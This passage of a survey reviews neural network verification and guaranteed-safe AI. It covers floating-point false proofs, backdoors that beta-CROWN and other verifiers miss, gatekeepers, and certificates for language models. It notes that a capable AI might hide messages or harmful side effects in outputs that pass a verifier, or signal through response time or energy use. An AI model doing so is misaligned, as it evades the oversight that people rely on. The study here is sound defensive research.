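A false proof is much harder to notice than a false counterexample. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) produced false proofs with MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just declared the network robust around it. Then they used the verifier to find the point in the ball where the network came closest to changing its answer, and altered that point by tiny random amounts until the network, running in ordinary software, misclassified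 it. They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, using five implementations of the network's calculations, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. An implementation that trades precision for speed accounted for 32 of the 82.

These networks were trained normally, but Jia and Rinard had moved each image to the very edge of what MIPVerify would accept, so the rate of 82 in 320 is a poor guide to how often ordinary proofs fail. CROWN, the bound propagation method behind beta-CROWN, uses looser bounds, which gave some protection. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and for none of the dimmed ones. But when Jia and Rinard could choose the network's weights, they got a false proof from CROWN too.

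*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that outward rounding does not fully solve the problem. Outward rounding guarantees a range that contains the exact result, but the deployed network may not compute the exact result, and its answer can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. For example, the exact sum of 512 ones, 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ is 512. A computer using the common 64-bit format gets 512 if it adds the numbers in that order. If it starts with 2⁵³ and then adds the ones one at a time, each 1 is lost to rounding, and the result after subtracting 2⁵³ is 0. A verifier that adds the ones first calculates the range [512, 512], which contains the exact sum but not the 0 that a network using the other order would compute.

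Szász and colleagues used sums like this to hide backdoors in a digit classifier. Each backdoor stays inactive under one kind of arithmetic and changes the network's answers under another. One of their networks, run in PyTorch on a GPU, classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time. They tested eight verifiers, including beta-CROWN. All eight missed a backdoor that reacts to numerical precision and the backdoor built from the sum of 512 ones, although none of the eight software and hardware settings they tried activated the second. Beta-CROWN also missed another order-dependent backdoor, which four of the other verifiers caught.

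The attacker must be able to design the weights and know where the network will run. The attack matters most to a buyer who relies on a verifier to approve a network from an untrusted source. An engineer who trained the network faces less risk. However, Jia and Rinard's results show that a proof with almost no margin can fail even without tampering.

Both groups suggest ways to close the gap, all of which require control over the deployed system. If the computer always uses the same precision and adds in the same known order, a verifier that follows exactly those steps can give bounds that hold for the real output. Alternatively, engineers can restrict the network's weights and neuron outputs to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the nearest grid point removes any small error. Szász and colleagues do not offer a working verifier for deployed networks, and they suspect that finding the worst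 order of addition is computationally intractable in general.

The same difficulty affects how researchers compare verifiers. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted a counterexample that missed the specification by a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the region, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organizers tightened the rule in 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the region, and the organizers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and any tool claiming a proof is wrong. If the output violates the property only with an allowance of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its result doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof.

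The fixed environment makes these decisions repeatable, but it also rounds its output, so a counterexample very close to the boundary could fail on another machine. The stricter rule also applies only to counterexamples. The organizers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A false proof can earn full points if no other tool finds one.

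## Guaranteed safe AI and the problem of large models

Bak and Tran could search for collisions only because they had a description of how aircraft move. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to all AI, including future systems capable of causing a catastrophe. Its 17 authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that testing can't give enough confidence in such systems, because an attacker may find failures the testers missed. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

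A guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

### From outputs to outcomes

Without a world model, a verifier can check only input-output properties, which relate a system's outputs to its inputs. With one, it can also check input-outcome properties, which concern what happens after the system produces an output. For ACAS Xu, an example of an input-output property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is ahead and closing, and an example of an input-outcome property is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other.

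The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because we may not know the exact probabilities. If a pedestrian steps into the road somewhere between 0% and 5% of the time, the set includes every distribution in that range, and the verifier has to prove the property for all of them. The result is a number between 0 and 1, such as a lower limit on the probability that no collision occurs, and the system passes if the number is high enough.

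Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. They don't rank beta-CROWN, but their definitions suggest where one of its robustness proofs would rank.

| Component | Likely level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 9 of 10 | It proves that no violation exists; level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read |
| Specification | 3 of 7 | Someone writes a formula by hand for one limited property |
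| World model | 0 of 5 | There is none |

The last row is debatable, because level 5 also uses no world model. At that level, the specification guarantees safety in every possible world. A robustness proof also holds in every possible world, but only because it covers the network's output and not its consequences. The closed-loop proofs of Li and colleagues would rank higher, since they include a model of the system that the network controls.

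### Checking outputs instead of weights

Dalrymple and colleagues give neural network verifiers one paragraph in their overview of related work and cite none of Wang's papers. A likely reason is that their proposal doesn't require a proof about a network's weights. The AI can remain a black box that proposes actions, as long as a verifier checks each action against the world model before anyone carries it out.

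Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, confirms this in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She largely agrees with critics that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, and writes that the approach is not meant to provide guarantees about such models. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, commented on her post that computing bounds on a network's behavior, as ReluVal does, works for simpler networks but is unlikely to be practical for transformers. He prefers a gatekeeper, a program that stands between the AI and the world. The AI must submit a solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A few hundred lines of code are enough to check the proof, even though finding it may be very hard.

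A proof about a network is finished before anyone uses the network and covers every input in a region. A gatekeeper has to approve each output separately and in time. It also needs a safe alternative when no proof is ready, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, isn't safe. Ammann describes an arrangement in which the AI stays in charge as long as the verifier can show that, over the next two steps or so, a simple backup controller could still return the system to safety. For ACAS Xu, this might mean showing that a standard evasive turn would still work after the next advisory. The verifier would not have to predict what 45 networks will advise over the next minute, but someone would have to verify the backup.

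A capable AI might also hide a message or a harmful side effect in a solution that passes the check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give the solution or refuse, and that choice conveys one bit of information. Another commenter noted that the AI could still send signals through its response time or energy use.

Engineers can also replace a network with ordinary software and verify the software instead. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives a toy example in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned it into Python code, and the researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly. That result is stronger than any proof about a bounded region. But addition has a short exact algorithm, and nobody knows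 one for recognizing a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that the rules of chess are much simpler than any program that plays it well.

### What certificates for language models cover

Language models fit the older specifications badly. A pixel can change by 1/255, but text changes by whole tokens (words or parts of words), and adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Nobody has a formula f that is positive for harmless answers and negative for harmful ones. The older verifiers also assume one output per input, whereas a language model picks each token at random from probabilities it computes, so one prompt can produce many answers. Even a small language model with 4 billion parameters is about 50,000 times larger than the vision transformers in VNN-COMP 2026.

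Researchers have therefore looked for other properties to certify. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to one prompt passes a chosen check, such as a search for private data. Suppose BEAVER has found passing responses with a total probability of 70% and failing responses with a total of 12%. The remaining 18% is unresolved, so the true probability of passing lies between 70% and 88%. BEAVER then extends the most likely unfinished response by every possible next token and updates the bounds. Like beta-CROWN, it uses branch and bound, but each branch is a continuation of the text instead of a case for a neuron.

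BEAVER's limits are proven, but each applies to only one prompt and one check. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a sampling method with the same budget. Each certificate proves that a model fails too often on that prompt. Proving that a model is safe is harder when answers are long, because the probability is spread over so many possible answers. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Claims about many prompts are statistical, because BEAVER can verify only a sample of them. For every task and model, the researchers found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the adversarial contexts they sampled from were risky.

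Other researchers have proved a bound that holds for every possible prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a small guide model to keep a chatbot on its topic. The guide has learned only from text on that topic, and it assigns each response y a probability G(y) without seeing the user's prompt. When the main model proposes a response of N tokens, the system releases it only if the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), where k sets how strict the test is. Otherwise the system tries again, up to T times, and then refuses. For every prompt,

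probability of answering y ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

An attacker can't get around this with a prompt that makes y likely, because such a prompt also raises the ratio, and the system rejects y when the ratio is too high. For example, suppose the guide gives each token of a ten-token off-topic answer a probability of 0.01. With k = 2 and one attempt, the system's probability of giving that answer is at most 4¹⁰ · 0.01¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion.

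However, this limit applies to a single answer, while an operator cares about the total probability of all forbidden answers. There are too many forbidden answers to list, so Emde and colleagues check a finite sample. If a billion forbidden answers each have a limit of one in a billion, the limits add up to 1 and don't restrict the total probability. The guarantee also covers only an answer's topic, not its quality, so dangerous medical advice in ordinary medical language may pass a medical guide.

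Most other certificates for language models rely on sampling, according to Wadhwa and colleagues. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical bound on how often a model makes things up in response to a given prompt. The bound holds at a chosen confidence level, and only if the sampled answers are independent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) extends bounds for single turns to whole conversations. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 99%, multiplying the bounds for 50 turns guarantees only a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, probability that the whole conversation is safe. The method gets a tighter bound by grouping similar parts of conversations and separately bounding the risk of staying within a group and the risk of moving between groups. The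 combined bound is still only as reliable as the bounds used to calculate it.

Wang's own work on language models relies on testing. ReCode (2023), on which Wang was one of two lead authors, evaluates the robustness of models that write code. It rewords programming tasks in ways that shouldn't change their meaning, then runs the programs the models write to see whether they still work.

### How accurate a world model has to be

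The best-known critique of the proposal is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. NASA engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the landing would succeed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

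Dickson also takes the proposal to promise failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that it doesn't, because a specification can itself allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a guarantee can take errors in the world model into account. Suppose that a verifier has proved a system safe for n steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system is then safe in the real world with probability at least

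(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At one step per second, the guarantee for a model that is right 99.9% of the time would fall to 37% in about 17 minutes. Keeping it at 99% for that long would require an ε of about 0.00001. The system may be much safer than the guarantee implies, since a wrong prediction doesn't always lead to harm. But the formula assumes that the error probability at each step is still at most ε when all earlier predictions were right. If we know only that each step, taken alone, has an error probability of at most 0.1%, the errors could be spread so that one is certain to occur within 1,000 steps, and the guarantee falls to zero.

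Much of the dispute concerns biology, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that machines that make DNA can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to people would mean simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Ammann answers that a cautious model is enough. If a verifier can show that none of a virus's proteins would let it enter a human cell, the virus can't infect anyone. Such a check would reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't need to predict the course of a disease. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers this kind of biological modeling far out of reach, since scientists don't know what much of human DNA and RNA does.

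Omohundro avoids the problem by having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and a machine that provably makes nothing else. This is far more practical, but it replaces an input-outcome property with an input-output one and leaves the board to judge outcomes. It is also less ambitious than the paper he co-wrote, which describes an AI that verifies whether the risk from any sequence is below a set limit.

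Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model could be good enough for an attack and not for a safety proof, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover every plan.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, a verifier needs a specification of which outcomes to forbid. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different action would have led to a better one. Suppose we rate a patient's health from 0 to 1 and take 0.7 as the default. A drug that leaves the patient at 0.4 causes harm if the patient would have been at 0.8 without it. Someone has to supply the rating, the default and a model of what would have happened otherwise. Dalrymple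 and colleagues also warn that a capable AI may exploit any gap between the formula and what people meant by it.

A commenter on Dickson's post shows how hard this is even when everything involved is software. We can prove that a program meets its own specification, but to prove that it will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of normal requests, we would have to describe everything that could go wrong in other people's systems. In the same discussion, Omohundro instead recommends designing infrastructure so that its owners can prove it secure against a defined class of attackers.

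Ammann also favors narrow applications. An operator doesn't need a general definition of harm to list the states that a power grid must not enter. Ammann doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that guarantees are necessary. In his comment on Ammann's post, he calls the proposal "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. His objection about domains is hard to dismiss, since general-purpose language models are among the systems that raise concern about advanced AI. Ammann's best answer is that secure power grids and computers would limit the damage any AI could do, including an unverified one.

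### Cheaper proofs

Formal proofs took a great deal of specialized work even for simple properties of software, which has long been a major objection to using them. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to take over much of this work. Progress since then has been fast. Researchers train language models with feedback from proof assistants, programs that check every step of a formal proof. In early 2025, Ammann reported that the success rate of such models on miniF2F, a set of formally stated mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% within a year.

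Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but not, in the near term, with models and specifications. Progress in theorem proving bears out his first prediction but doesn't test the second, because mathematical problems already come with exact statements. Fermat's Last Theorem can be specified in one line (no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2), and it needs no world model. There is no agreed specification of safety for a power grid, and an AI can prove that a grid meets a badly chosen specification just as quickly as a good one. Ammann expects AI to help people write world models and specifications too, by suggesting changes and finding counterexamples, but she wants human experts to be able to check the result.

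### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

*Safeguarded AI* is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, began the £59 million programme in 2024 under Dalrymple. The plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work behind gatekeepers, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only this way.

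The programme has since dropped its machine-learning part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modeling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the same capabilities soon. Ammann, who took over as director, judges in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code that runs on millions of Android devices.

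Earlier work suggests that this is a realistic place to start. In a program at DARPA, the American defense research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter built to carry a crew. Ammann expects that as AI writes more of the proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to review them. The programme also covers neural networks. For a network that controls a power grid, a direct proof of stability may be infeasible, so the plan proposes training a second network to serve as a Lyapunov function, which a verifier can then check. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
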